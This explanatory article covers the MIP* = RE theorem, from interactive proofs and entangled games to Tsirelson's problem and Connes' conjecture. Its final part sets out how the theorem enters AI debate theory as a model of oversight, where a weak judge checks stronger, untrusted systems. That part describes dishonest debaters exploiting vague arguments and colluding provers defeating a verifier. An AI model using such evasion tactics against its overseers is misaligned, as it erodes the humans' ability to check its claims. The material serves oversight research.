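# MIP* = RE and the limits of what AI debate can verify

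## How a weak verifier can check claims it could not work out

MIP* = RE is a theorem in computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time, memory or outside help needed to solve or check them. Ji, Natarajan and colleagues (2020) proved it in a paper of the same name. MIP* is the class of claims that a computer with little time can check by questioning several powerful, untrusted machines that share quantum entanglement, a physical link that correlates their answers without letting them communicate. RE is a class of problems that includes some that no computer can solve. The theorem settled old questions in physics and pure mathematics, and researchers on AI oversight now use it to mark the outer limit of what a weak judge could learn from stronger systems it does not trust. It belongs to a line of results about checking that starts with ordinary written proofs.

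### Written proofs

Complexity theory deals mostly with yes-or-no questions. For example, given a graph, which is a network of points (vertices) and lines that join them (edges), can each vertex be given one of three colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour? Every graph can be written as a string of bits. The set of strings that describe three-colourable graphs is a language, and answering the question for one graph means deciding whether its string belongs to that language.

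Anyone who has found a colouring can write it down as a proof, and checking it is easy because it only requires comparing the colours at the two ends of each edge. The party that supplies the proof is the prover, and the party that checks it is the verifier. The verifier must run in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. NP is the class of languages that have such a verifier with two properties. Completeness means that for every input in the language, there is some proof the verifier accepts. Soundness means that for an input outside the language, the verifier rejects every proof, so it does not need to trust the prover.

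Finding a proof may be much harder than checking it. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) gives the example of a Sudoku, which can take a long time to fill in but only seconds to check. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time with no help. Whether P equals NP was still an open question at the end of November 2026, though most computer scientists expect that it does not.

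A written proof works well for the claim that a graph has a three-colouring, but nobody knows how to write a short proof for every graph that has none. The obvious proof goes through every possible colouring and points to a clash in each, and a graph with 100 vertices has about 5 × 10^47 possible colourings.

### Questions and coin flips

In the 1980s complexity theorists loosened the idea of a proof by letting the verifier toss coins and ask the prover questions instead of reading a finished text. Completeness now means that a prover can make a true claim pass with a probability of at least, say, two thirds, and soundness means that no prover can make a false claim pass with a probability above one third. The exact figures hardly matter, because the verifier can repeat the procedure and take the majority outcome.

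The standard example is graph non-isomorphism. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the vertices of one turns it into the other. A prover can show that two graphs are isomorphic by writing down the relabelling, but to show that they are not, it seems to need to rule out every relabelling. Whether graph non-isomorphism is in NP remains an open question.

The verifier can check that two graphs are not isomorphic by questioning the prover. It tosses a coin to choose one of the graphs, shuffles the labels of its vertices at random, and asks the prover which graph the result came from, keeping the coin and the shuffle secret. If the graphs differ in structure, a prover with unlimited computing power can compare the shuffled graph with both originals and always answer correctly. If they are isomorphic, a random shuffle of the first looks exactly like a random shuffle of the second, so the prover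 can only guess and is right half the time, however powerful it is. Over 20 rounds with fresh coins and shuffles, a prover defending a false claim has less than a one in a million chance of answering every round correctly.

The prover sends a single bit per round. That bit is evidence only because the verifier knows the right answer in advance and the prover can know it only if the claim is true. It would be worthless as a written proof, since anyone could write down a 0 or a 1.

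IP is the class of languages that a polynomial-time verifier can check in this way with one prover. In 1990 Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, and then Shamir, showed that IP = PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the length of the input. Because a machine can reuse its memory, such a computation may run for exponentially many steps. A typical PSPACE problem is working out who wins a board game of limited length under perfect play. The proof that IP = PSPACE translates the prover's claim into equations between polynomials. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a verifier who tests a false equation at a random point will very probably detect the error. Complexity theorists believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP, though nobody has proved that the two differ.

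Completeness guarantees that some prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, but not that any given prover will. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests language-model agents as provers. Its tasks include 40 cases with protocols of several rounds, in which every claim was true. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol convinced the verifier in 21 of the 40 on average. In 8 cases it found the right method but still failed, for instance by mishandling the protocol. A false claim would still have been no easier to pass, because soundness does not depend on the prover's skill.

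### A second prover in a separate room

The next step was to give the verifier two provers who may agree on a plan beforehand but cannot communicate once the questioning begins. Ji and colleagues explain what this adds with a game about cuts. A cut divides the vertices of a graph into two groups, and an edge crosses the cut if its ends lie in different groups. Suppose the verifier knows that the graph either has a cut that at least 90% of the edges cross or has no cut that more than 60% cross. The provers claim that a 90% cut exists.

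The verifier picks an edge at random, then tosses a separate coin for each prover to decide which of the edge's two vertices to send. Each prover sees only its own vertex and replies with 0 or 1 to say which group the vertex is in. The provers win if they give the same answer when they received the same vertex, or different answers when they received different vertices.

When a 90% cut exists, the provers can agree on it in advance and answer according to it. Half the time they receive the same vertex, and they always win. The other half, they receive the two ends of an edge and win if it crosses the cut, which has probability at least 0.9. Their chance of winning is therefore at least 1/2 + 1/2 × 0.9 = 0.95.

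Now take a graph in which no cut is crossed by more than 60% of the edges. A prover who sees only its own vertex can do no better than fix an answer for every vertex beforehand, so each prover's strategy is a cut. Shared coin tosses would only let the provers choose between such strategies at random. Let α be the share of same-vertex rounds that they lose and β the share of opposite-ends rounds that they lose. If an edge has ends u and v, the first prover's answer for u differs from the second prover's answer for v, and the two provers agree about v, then the first prover's answers for u and v differ and the edge crosses its cut. An edge can miss that cut only where one of these conditions fails, so at most a fraction α + β of the edges miss it. But every cut of this graph misses at least 40% of the edges, so α + β is at least 0.4. The overall chance of losing is the average of α and β, so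 it is at least 0.2, and the provers win at most 80% of the time. Ji and colleagues use a looser version of the argument and give the limit as 0.9. That is still below 0.95, so the verifier can tell the two cases apart by playing many rounds and counting wins.

The argument works only if the provers are kept apart. A single prover who saw both questions could answer 0 and 0 when the vertices matched and 0 and 1 when they did not. It would therefore win every round on every graph. Asking the two questions one after the other would not help, because the prover could fit its second answer to the first.

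The cut problem itself doesn't require this game, because the prover could write down the cut and the verifier could count the edges. But the game greatly reduces how much the verifier has to read. It only names one random edge and compares two bits, which takes time proportional to the logarithm of the size of the graph. The verifier can therefore play on graphs that nobody could write out. A short program that takes the number of an edge and returns the labels of its two ends can describe a graph with 2^300 vertices, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A list of which vertex belongs to which group would have 2^300 entries, but the verifier can still ask two provers about one edge. Since neither prover knows what the other was asked, they can agree reliably only if both answer from the same fixed list. The verifier can therefore check a few entries of that list without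 reading the rest.

Spot checks of this kind miss a list that is wrong in only one place. This isn't a problem in the cut game, because the gap between 90% and 60% means that if the claim is false, every possible list is wrong about a large share of the edges. For problems without such a gap, the verifier can require the provers to hold the proof in a redundant code, in which a single error changes a large part of the text. Babai, Fortnow and Lund used a code of this sort in 1990 to prove that MIP = NEXP. MIP is the class of languages that a polynomial-time verifier can check with several separated provers, and NEXP is the class of problems whose yes-answers have a proof checkable in exponential time. Vidick (2020) writes in *Interaction + Entanglement = Efficient Proofs of Halting* that work following from this result led to efficient cryptographic schemes and to proofs that many problems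 are hard even to solve approximately.

Complexity theorists strongly believe, but have not proved, that several provers can establish more than one can. Fortnow (2026) recalls in *Open No More* that nobody knew the answer when he wrote his thesis in 1989. The theorem of the following year turned this into the question of whether NEXP is larger than PSPACE. Bouland, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide newer evidence in *BQP ⊆ IP Does Not Relativize*. Together with earlier work, their result describes an imaginary black box such that, if every party may consult it, several provers can establish things that one prover cannot. This evidence is limited, because the theorems IP = PSPACE and MIP = NEXP can themselves fail once such boxes are allowed. By contrast, NEXP is provably larger than NP, so two separated provers can convince a polynomial-time verifier of some things that no written proof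 short enough for it to read could establish.

### Halting

A computer with enough time could settle every problem in NEXP alone, by trying all the possible proofs. No amount of time is enough for the halting problem, which asks whether a given program eventually stops or runs forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm answers this question for every program, according to The Conversation's *Major quantum computational breakthrough is shaking up physics and maths*. Many mathematical questions can be restated as questions about whether a program halts. For example, a program that goes through the whole numbers looking for a counterexample to a conjecture halts exactly if the conjecture is false.

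Suppose some program D could always tell whether a given program halts on a given input. Then one could write a program T that takes the text of any program and uses D to check whether that program halts when it receives its own text as input. T runs forever if D answers "halts" and stops if D answers "runs forever". When T receives its own text, either answer from D is wrong, so D cannot exist.

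R contains the problems for which some program always outputs the correct yes or no after finitely many steps. RE contains the problems for which a machine will eventually output yes if the answer is yes (Wakeham 2020). If the answer is no, the machine may run forever. coRE contains the problems for which a program eventually confirms every no, but may run forever if the answer is yes. The halting problem is in RE because one can run the program and wait for it to stop. One can also turn any problem in RE into a question about halting. To do this, one writes a program that searches for confirmation of a yes and stops when it finds it, then asks whether that program halts.

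If a program halts, the complete record of its run is a finite witness that it does. Some programs are easy to prove non-halting, such as one whose only instruction is to go back to the start, but non-halting programs in general have no finite witness that a computer could recognise. If they all did, one could take any program and alternate between running it for another step and testing the next candidate witness. Eventually either the program would stop or a witness would turn up, so this procedure would decide the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. The same argument shows that any problem in both RE and coRE is also in R.

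The witness for halting is finite, but its length has no computable bound in terms of the program's length. If it had one, a computer could solve the halting problem, which is undecidable, by running each program for that long and concluding that any program still running would never stop. NP proofs have polynomial length and NEXP proofs have at most exponential length, but a halting program may run for so long that even the number of steps, written out in digits, is too long for a polynomial-time verifier to read. Two separated provers who share no entanglement cannot enable the verifier to check halting in general, because they let it check only claims in NEXP, and every problem in NEXP is decidable.

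People who supervise AI systems face a similar imbalance when a system gives answers that they could not have worked out. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training such systems by having two of them argue before a human judge, each trying to win. To gauge what the judge could learn, they replaced the person with a polynomial-time algorithm, which made the judge a verifier and the debaters provers. They warned that the results were "analogies only".

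## How entangled provers can prove that a program halts

By questioning two separated provers who share only a plan, a verifier can check claims about any problem in NEXP. The only change in MIP* is that the provers also share entangled quantum particles. The verifier is still a classical polynomial-time computer, and its questions and the provers' answers are still strings of classical bits.

### The CHSH game

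The simplest example of what entanglement adds is the CHSH game, named after the physicists Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt. The verifier tosses two coins and sends each prover one of the results as a question, 0 or 1. Each prover replies with 0 or 1. The provers win if they give different answers when both questions are 1, and the same answer otherwise.

Without entanglement, the provers can win at most three quarters of the time. Suppose each prover has fixed its answer to each question. To win all three cases that call for equal answers, the first prover's answer to 0 must match both of the second prover's answers, and the second prover's answer to 0 must match both of the first prover's. All four answers are then the same, so the provers lose when both questions are 1. They can win the other three cases by always answering 0, so the classical value of the game is 3/4.

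Now suppose the provers share an EPR pair, which is two maximally entangled quantum bits (qubits), and each prover holds one. A prover can measure its qubit at any angle and gets 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the two angles differ by θ, the results agree with probability cos²θ. The first prover measures at 0° for question 0 and at 45° for question 1, while the second uses 22.5° and −22.5°. The angles then differ by 22.5° in the three cases where the answers must match and by 67.5° in the case where they must differ. In every case the provers win with probability cos² 22.5° = 1/2 + 1/(2√2), or about 0.854, and no amount of entanglement allows a higher probability. They still cannot send each other messages this way, because each prover gets 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the other does.

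The entangled value of a game is the highest winning probability that provers sharing finite-dimensional entanglement can approach. In effect, they may share any finite number of qubits.

### Help for cheats and help for the verifier

Entanglement could weaken the verifier by helping the provers coordinate their cheating. As Vidick recounts in *Interaction + Entanglement = Efficient Proofs of Halting*, the first strong hint of this came from the Magic Square game. In this game, two provers claim to have filled a three-by-three grid with 0s and 1s so that every row has an even sum and every column an odd sum. No such grid exists, because the total of all nine entries would be even when added up by rows and odd when added up by columns. The verifier asks one prover for the three entries of a random row or column and the other for one of those entries, then checks the sum and whether the answers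 match. Unentangled provers must fail on at least one of the 18 possible pairs of questions, but provers who share two EPR pairs can pass every time, so the verifier would accept their false claim.

Cleve, Høyer, Toner and Watrous, who introduced MIP* in 2004, found a family of games in which entanglement appears to reduce the verifier's power. In these games, as in CHSH, the outcome depends only on whether two answer bits agree. Without entanglement, such games can verify every problem in NEXP, but with it they can verify at most the problems in EXP, which a computer can solve alone in exponential time. Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist who wrote about MIP* = RE when it appeared in January 2020, recalled that experts had originally expected entanglement to reduce the verifier's power if it had any effect.

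But entanglement also lets the verifier set harder tests. For example, the verifier can demand an 80% success rate at CHSH, which honest provers can reach only if they are entangled. The verifier may therefore be able to check some true claims that unentangled provers could not defend. More correlation doesn't always help, though. Aaronson points out that if the provers could use every correlation that doesn't let them communicate, including those that quantum mechanics rules out, the verifier could check only problems in EXP.

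For years nobody knew whether entanglement made the verifier weaker or stronger overall. In 2012 Ito and Vidick showed that the games behind MIP = NEXP keep approximately the same value when the provers share entanglement, so the verifier can still check every problem in NEXP. Vidick then expected a proof that it could check nothing more. Instead, Natarajan and Wright proved in 2019 that the verifier can check every problem in NEEXP, the class whose yes-answers have a proof checkable in doubly exponential time, roughly 2^(2^n) steps for an input of length n. NEEXP is provably larger than NEXP, so entanglement makes the verifier stronger.

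### The theorem and its easy half

Ji and colleagues proved that a polynomial-time procedure can turn any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a program, into a game in which a verifier asks two provers one round of questions. If the program halts, the game has entangled value 1, and provers with a finite amount of entanglement can win every time. If the program runs forever, the entangled value is at most 1/2. The verifier's work is polynomial in the length of the program's text, however long the program runs.

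Since every problem in RE can be turned into a question about halting, MIP* contains RE. The reverse inclusion is much easier to prove. Suppose a game has an entangled value of at least 2/3 if the answer to some question is yes and at most 1/3 if it is no. A strategy with finite entanglement can be described by a finite list of numbers that specify the shared state and the measurements, so a computer can calculate how often it wins. The computer can try strategies of increasing dimension, with increasing precision, and stop when it finds one that wins more than half the time. It will eventually find one if the answer is yes and search forever if the answer is no, which RE permits.

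The amount of entanglement that provers may need has no computable bound, just like the length of a witness for halting. If it had one, the search could stop at that bound and output "no", which would decide the halting problem.

### Compressing a game

To show that MIP* contains RE, Ji and colleagues built a procedure that compresses games. It takes a numbered family of games, G(1), G(2), G(3) and so on, in which the verifier of G(n) runs in time polynomial in n. It produces a new family whose nth game replaces G(2^n) but still has a verifier that runs in time polynomial in n. If provers can win G(2^n) with certainty, they can also win the compressed game with certainty. If G(2^n) has value at most 1/2, so does the compressed game.

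Earlier work had achieved parts of this. Natarajan and Wright's compression preserved the gap between 1 and 1/2 but worked only once. In 2019 Fitzsimons, Ji, Vidick and Yuen found a procedure that worked repeatedly, but the gap shrank with repetition. Vidick writes that Yuen noticed that making the gap shrink even somewhat more slowly would be enough to show that no computer can approximate the entangled value.

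Compression begins with self-testing, in which the verifier infers from the provers' answers what they are doing with their qubits. Provers who win CHSH with probability 0.854 must be sharing an EPR pair and measuring it essentially as described above, and provers who win with nearly that probability must be using nearly that strategy. A more elaborate test checks for N EPR pairs with questions of length polynomial in log N, so the verifier can check for about 2^n pairs with questions of length polynomial in n.

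In the second step, called introspection, the provers generate their own questions. The questions in G(2^n) are too long for the new verifier to write down, so it tells the provers to measure their EPR pairs and treat the results as the random bits from which the old verifier would have computed its questions. Each prover must learn its own question without learning too much about the other's. For example, one question may be a random line and the other a random point on it. Some of the EPR pairs then determine the point, and others determine the direction of the line. The verifier tells the prover who receives the point to measure the direction qubits at a different angle, which by the uncertainty principle erases what it could have learned about the direction. Further tests catch a prover that doesn't follow these instructions.

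The questions are now short, but the answers are still exponentially long. To shorten them, the verifier asks the provers for a probabilistically checkable proof that the old verifier would have accepted their answers. Such a proof is so redundant that reading a few short pieces is enough to detect a false claim. A prover needs to know both questions and both answers to write it, so the verifier has one prover play both parts and compares its answers with those of the other, which plays only one. Playing both parts could ruin an honest strategy, because measuring a quantum system to answer one question can disturb the answer to another. Ji and colleagues avoid this problem by using games in which honest provers can make both measurements in either order with the same results, and by ensuring that each compression step preserves this property.

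These steps weaken the test, so a game with value at most 1/2 may end up with a value much closer to 1. Parallel repetition restores the gap by having the provers play many copies of the game at once and counting a win only if they win every copy. Entangled provers can correlate their answers across copies, and in 2020 nobody had proved for all games that their chances of winning fall exponentially with the number of copies, as one would expect. Ji and colleagues used a modified form of repetition for which a proof existed. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented an AI-generated proof of the general theorem for all two-player games.

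The compressed game must also be compressible. Natarajan and Wright's method worked for only one pattern of questions and produced a more complicated one. Ji and colleagues found a broader class of patterns that compression preserves. In this class, a random string determines both questions through a small, fixed number of linear calculations, each of which may depend on the results of earlier ones.

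### A repair to the proof

The redundant proofs consist of polynomials, so the verifier needs a low-degree test to check that the provers are answering from a genuine polynomial. The verifier asks one prover for the value at a point and the other for the values along a line through that point, then compares their answers. The first version of the paper relied on an earlier theorem of Vidick's that a test of this kind remains sound against entangled provers. A mistake was later found in the proof of that theorem, and the authors had to replace this component.

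Ji and colleagues replaced the test with one whose soundness they proved in a separate paper later in 2020. The new test limits the polynomial's degree in each variable separately instead of its total degree. The term x²y², for example, has total degree 4 but degree 2 in each variable. The theorem did not change. In October 2026 they published a proof of it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. That proof uses OpenAI's general theorem on parallel repetition.

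### The halting game

Ji and colleagues use compression to define a family of games, G, for any given program. In G(n), the verifier first runs the program for n steps. If the program halts within those steps, the provers win whatever they answer. If it doesn't, the verifier compresses the family G and plays the compressed version of G(2^n).

For example, if n = 4, the verifier runs the program for 4 steps, although the actual construction has to start from a larger constant. If the program is still running, the verifier plays the compressed version of G(16), whose rules require running the program for 16 steps. If it still hasn't halted, the rules of G(16) lead to G(65,536), and then to G(2^65,536), where 2^65,536 is a number with 19,729 digits. The verifier itself runs only the first 4 steps and one short test, and the provers have to do the rest.

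This definition refers to itself, because the verifier needs the text of its own program in order to compress it. Programs can get their own text by a standard trick. One writes a program F that takes a program's text as input and builds its instructions from that text, then gives F its own text as the input. The resulting verifier is a fixed point, meaning that the family it compresses is the one it belongs to. It doesn't loop forever, because it writes out the compressed rules only once and then applies them.

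Suppose the program halts after 50,000 steps. Then the provers win G(65,536) automatically. Compression preserves the ability to win with certainty, so they can also win G(16) with certainty, and therefore G(4).

If the program never halts, there is no such starting point. Compression guarantees that G(4) has value at most 1/2 if G(16) does, and that G(16) does if G(65,536) does, but this chain never ends. Ji and colleagues complete the argument by tracking how much entanglement the provers need. To win a compressed game more than half the time, provers need at least half the entanglement dimension that the larger game would require, and at least a minimum dimension that grows doubly exponentially with the game's number. Along the chain, this minimum grows faster than the repeated halving reduces it. Winning G(4) more than half the time would therefore take more than any finite amount of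 entanglement, so its entangled value is at most 1/2.

### Tsirelson's problem

The entangled value assumes that each prover has its own quantum system. Physicists also use a looser description, the commuting-operator model, in which both provers measure a single system and the only requirement is that the order of their measurements makes no difference. The two descriptions allow the same correlations if the system is finite-dimensional. Boris Tsirelson at first stated that they agree in general, but others pointed out that this was not obvious. Tsirelson's problem asks whether finite-dimensional entanglement can approximate every correlation that commuting measurements can produce.

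MIP* = RE implies that a game's entangled value does not always equal its commuting value, which is the maximum winning probability for provers with commuting measurements. If the two were always equal, two searches could together decide the halting problem. One searches through strategies and approaches the entangled value from below. The other uses a method that Navascués, Pironio and Acín published in 2008 to calculate a series of upper limits that approach the commuting value from above.

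Suppose the two values were the same for every game. To find out whether a program halts, one could construct its game and alternate between the two searches. If the program halts, the search from below eventually finds a strategy that wins more than half the time. If it never halts, both values are at most 1/2, so the search from above eventually finds an upper limit below 1. One of the searches would therefore always stop and give the answer, but Turing showed that no procedure can do this for every program. So there must be a program that never halts and for which neither search stops. Its game has an entangled value of at most 1/2 but a commuting value of 1.

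This argument doesn't identify the game, but Ji and colleagues also constructed a specific one. Its verifier runs the search from above on the game being played and lets the provers win if the search stops. If the commuting value were below 1, the search would stop after some number of steps. The provers would then win every game in the family beyond that number, and by compression they would be certain to win this game too, which contradicts the assumption. The commuting value is therefore 1, the search never stops, and the entangled value is at most 1/2 by the argument about growing entanglement.

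According to Lin (2025), in *MIPco = coRE*, this game has around 10^20 possible questions and answers, too many for an experiment. Ji and colleagues believe 10^20 is an upper bound but have not proved it. It is also doubtful that there is anything in nature to measure. In a comment on Aaronson's blog, the mathematician Tobias Fritz argued that in any sensible quantum field theory, measurements at a distance fit the model in which each side has its own system.

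### Provers with commuting measurements

MIPco is the class of problems that the verifier can check if the provers may use commuting measurements. The search from above eventually confirms every no-answer, so MIPco lies inside coRE. Lin's main result is that MIPco also contains all of coRE, which follows from showing that the same compression procedure works for commuting measurements. A verifier facing such provers could therefore check that a program never halts. Provers with finite-dimensional entanglement cannot establish this in general, since halting would then be decidable.

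Lin also simplified the proof of compression and found a proof of MIP* = RE that relies on compression and the search from below, without tracking entanglement. In outline, the verifier of game n runs the program for n steps, in parallel with a search for a strategy that wins the starting game more than half the time. The provers win if the program halts first and lose if the search succeeds first. If neither finishes within n steps, the verifier plays the compressed version of the next game in the chain.

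If the search succeeded first, all later games would be impossible to win, and compression would limit the value of the starting game to at most 1/2. But the search would have found a strategy that does better than 1/2, so this cannot happen. If the program halts, it must therefore finish first, and the provers can win the starting game with certainty. If it never halts, the search never succeeds either, so the value is at most 1/2.

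### Connes' embedding conjecture

In 1976 the mathematician Alain Connes raised a question about certain infinite-dimensional systems of operators, which are roughly infinite matrices. Every operator in these systems has a trace, a kind of average value. Connes asked whether, given finitely many operators from such a system, one can always find finite matrices whose products have nearly the same traces as the corresponding products of the operators. The conjecture that one always can became known as Connes' embedding conjecture.

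Fritz and, independently, Junge and co-authors showed that if Connes' conjecture is true, the answer to Tsirelson's question is yes. Ozawa later proved the converse. MIP* = RE showed that the answer to Tsirelson's question is no, so it also refuted Connes' conjecture. The proof did not produce an explicit system that finite matrices cannot approximate. That would require describing a perfect commuting strategy for the separating game, and the proof shows only that the game's commuting value is 1.

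It also left open whether such a system can arise from a group, which is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of an object. In *Spectral gap, internality of relative commutants, and non-hyperlinear groups*, Alekseev, Liu and Thom (2026) showed that it can by proving that some groups are not hyperlinear, meaning that finite matrices cannot faithfully approximate how their elements combine. This is another refutation of Connes' conjecture, and it does not use games or compression. An automated system running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the original proof in September 2026 from instructions that specified the problem but gave no mathematical strategy.

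Gao, Yu and Zhi (2026) soon used the result to construct a much smaller separating game in *An Explicit Counterexample to Tsirelson's Problem via a Linear System Game*, and they checked the proof in Lean. The game is in the style of the Magic Square, with 1,417,152 equations in 1,889,684 variables. The verifier asks one prover for the three values in an equation and the other for one of those values. Provers with commuting measurements can win every time, while those with finite-dimensional entanglement cannot win with probability arbitrarily close to 1. But the gap is far smaller than the one between 1 and 1/2 in the game of Ji and colleagues, because even provers with no entanglement can win with probability 1 − 1/4,251,456.

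## How the theorem entered the theory of AI debate

AI researchers came to MIP* = RE through the practice of ranking oversight schemes by the hardest problems each scheme lets a weak judge settle. Irving and colleagues started this practice in 2018 with debate. They modeled the judge as a polynomial-time algorithm, gave the debaters unlimited computing power, and assumed optimal play, in which each debater uses a best possible strategy.

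### Debate and PSPACE

A judge with no help can answer only questions in P. Suppose one debater, the proponent, may make a statement x before the judge decides. The answer is then yes exactly if there is an x that the judge accepts, and such questions make up NP. If a second debater, the challenger, may reply with a statement y, the proponent wins only if there is an x that the judge accepts for every y. Each further move adds another "there is" or "for every" to the condition. When the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, these conditions express exactly the problems in PSPACE. Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995), in *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes*, trace this link between games and PSPACE to 1981 work by Chandra and co-authors.

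Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the primes below 2^n. The proponent states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If the total is wrong, at least one half is wrong too, and the challenger identifies a wrong half. The proponent then splits that half, and so on. For n = 10, there are 172 primes below 1,024, with 97 below 512 and 75 above. A proponent who claims 173 has to overstate at least one of the two halves. After ten halvings the debaters disagree about a single number, and the judge can test whether it is prime. For n = 300, the debate takes 300 halvings, although nobody could check every number in the range.

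Ordinary debate cannot settle problems outside PSPACE. A computer can work out who wins by exploring the possible debates one at a time, and Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020) point out in *Writeup* that this takes only as much memory as one transcript. The transcript has polynomial length because the judge has to read it.

When Irving and colleagues called such results analogies, they meant that they did not expect real machine-learning systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. They hoped the limit would come from the systems and their training rather than from the judge's feedback.

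### Cross-examination

A prime count is short enough for the judge to read. Other arguments depend on things too large or subtle to describe exactly, and a dishonest debater can exploit the vagueness. Barnes and colleagues encountered this problem when they had people debate physics puzzles. In one puzzle, an iceberg containing an air bubble floats in a tub, and the air escapes. The dishonest debater argued that the iceberg then sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means the ice alone, it does displace more water, but the tub need not overflow. If it means the ice and the air together, the displacement doesn't change. The debater could switch to whichever meaning avoided the latest objection, and the opponent had too little space to explain the switch to the judge.

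Cross-examination lets a debater question copies of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate. A copy doesn't know what has happened since, or what other copies have answered, so it cannot tailor its answer to the current objection. If the copies disagree about whether the iceberg includes the air, the questioner shows the judge the contradiction. If they agree, the questioner knows which step of the argument to attack.

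Independent answers can commit a debater to a list of values too long for anyone to write out. Suppose a short program generates conditions on 2^300 variables, each of which can be 0 or 1, and each condition involves only three variables. The proponent claims that some choice of values meets every condition. The challenger may ask a fresh copy of the proponent for the value of any variable. Like the separated provers in the cut game, the copies can agree reliably only if they all answer from one fixed list, which here contains 2^300 values. If the claim is false, that list breaks at least one condition. The challenger names the condition, and the judge checks the three values it involves. Deciding whether a suitable list exists is as hard as any problem in NEXP, so debate with cross-examination can decide every problem in NEXP. The argument assumes that the challenger can find the broken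 condition. Barnes and colleagues justify this assumption by making the debaters copies of the same system, so that any information available to one is available to the other.

### Hubinger's ranking

In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Hubinger (2020) applied the same measure to other schemes for training AI systems. A scheme reaches a complexity class if a polynomial-time human has a strategy that makes the optimal trained system answer every question in the class correctly. Hubinger published a first list on 16 July 2020 and a corrected one six days later.

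In the corrected list, training a system to imitate a human directly reaches P, and debate reaches PSPACE. Four schemes reach EXP:

- Imitative amplification trains a system to predict the answers of a human who can consult that same system.
- Approval-based amplification trains the system to win the approval of such a human.
- Recursive reward modelling first trains a model of the evaluations that people make with AI help, then trains a system to score well on it.
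- Market making trains one system to predict what a human will conclude and another to find arguments that change the prediction.

Debate with cross-examination reaches NEXP. Versions of imitative amplification and market making that use pointers reach R, the highest class any of the proposals reaches. Pointers are references to places in an object too large for the judge to read.

All these entries are lower bounds, so a scheme may settle more than its place in the list suggests. Imitative amplification, approval-based amplification and recursive reward modelling rose from PSPACE in the first list only because the proofs changed. In the better proof, the human answers questions such as "which symbol is in cell j after i steps?" by asking the system a few questions about step i − 1. A computation may run for 2^300 steps, but each step number has at most 91 digits, so the human can read it.

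### Human judgement as a black box

Irving and Simon Marshall added MIP* = RE to this ranking in a June 2025 post. They argued that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. A theorem relativises if it stays true when all parties can consult the same oracle, a black box that answers questions but that nobody can look inside. A human judge resembles an oracle because one can ask a person whether a clause in a contract is sound, but nobody can write the person out as a circuit of logic gates. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* also models human judgement as an oracle, which rules on each step of an AI system's computation.

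The proof that IP = PSPACE needs the circuit because it replaces each "x and y" in the circuit with the product xy, and each "x or y" with 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These formulas match the logic when x and y are 0 or 1, but they also have values for the other elements of a finite field, a finite set of numbers that one can add, multiply and divide. The verifier catches false claims by testing the formulas at random elements, such as x = 5. This test doesn't work for human judgment, because a person may be able to judge a text encoded in 0s and 1s but can't judge one whose first bit is 5.

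A simple example shows that the problem is not limited to this one proof. Suppose the claim is that a box returns no for all 2^300 possible questions, when it actually returns yes for one of them. A dishonest prover can behave exactly as an honest one would if the box always returned no. The verifier can detect the lie only by asking the box that one question, which it has almost no chance of finding. Several provers can do the same together, with or without entanglement. So IP = PSPACE, MIP = NEXP and MIP* = RE all fail for some boxes. But a challenger can refute the claim by naming the question, and the judge then needs to ask the box only once.

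Irving's post therefore pairs each class with two protocols:

| Class | Protocol that does not relativise | Protocol that relativises |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One prover | Two competing provers |
| NEXP | Two provers who may collude but cannot communicate | Two competing provers who can question copies of each other |
| RE | Two provers who may collude and share entangled qubits | Two competing provers with pointers into a state of any size |

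Competing provers don't need finite fields because the challenger looks for the error and can point to it, even if it is the only one in an uncoded proof. The proof of MIP = NEXP needs its redundant code, made of polynomials over a finite field, only because the verifier checks places at random. Relying on a challenger requires a much stronger assumption about incentives. The protocols in the middle column stay sound even if every prover is dishonest, while those on the right need two debaters who really try to beat each other.

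Irving calls MIP* = RE "very silly", though in a good way, because no real computer will have an unboundedly large internal state. The post includes the theorem to complete the comparison and does not propose building AI systems that share qubits. Few other works on AI oversight invoke it. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, comes fairly close when it asks in its research agenda whether techniques from multi-prover proofs could improve a newer form of debate.

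### Exceptions to the rule

Later papers have paid more attention to the rule about relativisation. Irving offered it as a heuristic and said an exception might be good news, since techniques that do not relativise are often stronger. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) found two kinds of exception, in which one prover is enough even though the computation consults a black box.

In one of them, the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same if a small share of the human answers are wrong. The prover runs the whole computation and cryptographically commits to a list of every question to the human and every answer. It then proves that the result follows from the list, and the verifier asks the human a random sample of the questions again. Suppose the result stays the same when up to 1% of the answers are false. If more than 1% are false, a sample of 200 misses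 them all with a probability of at most 0.99^200, or about 13%, and repeating the procedure lowers this further. The box with one hidden yes is not robust at all, because a single answer determines the result. Chen and colleagues argue that tasks which depend on human judgement ought to be robust, since people make mistakes.

The other exception is a box that computes a low-degree polynomial and can also be queried at the elements of a finite field. The verifier then needs to query it only once. Irving leaves open whether MIP* = RE passes a related test called algebrisation, which lets the verifier query a low-degree polynomial extension of the box. Even for MIP = NEXP, the answer depends on the definitions. According to *Affine Relativization*, that theorem passes if the NEXP machine may make only polynomial-length queries to the box, and fails otherwise.

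Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, instead consider a human expert who digitally signs every answer. A single prover can then show that the answers are genuine, so the verifier no longer needs an honest opponent, though it must trust whoever holds the signing key.

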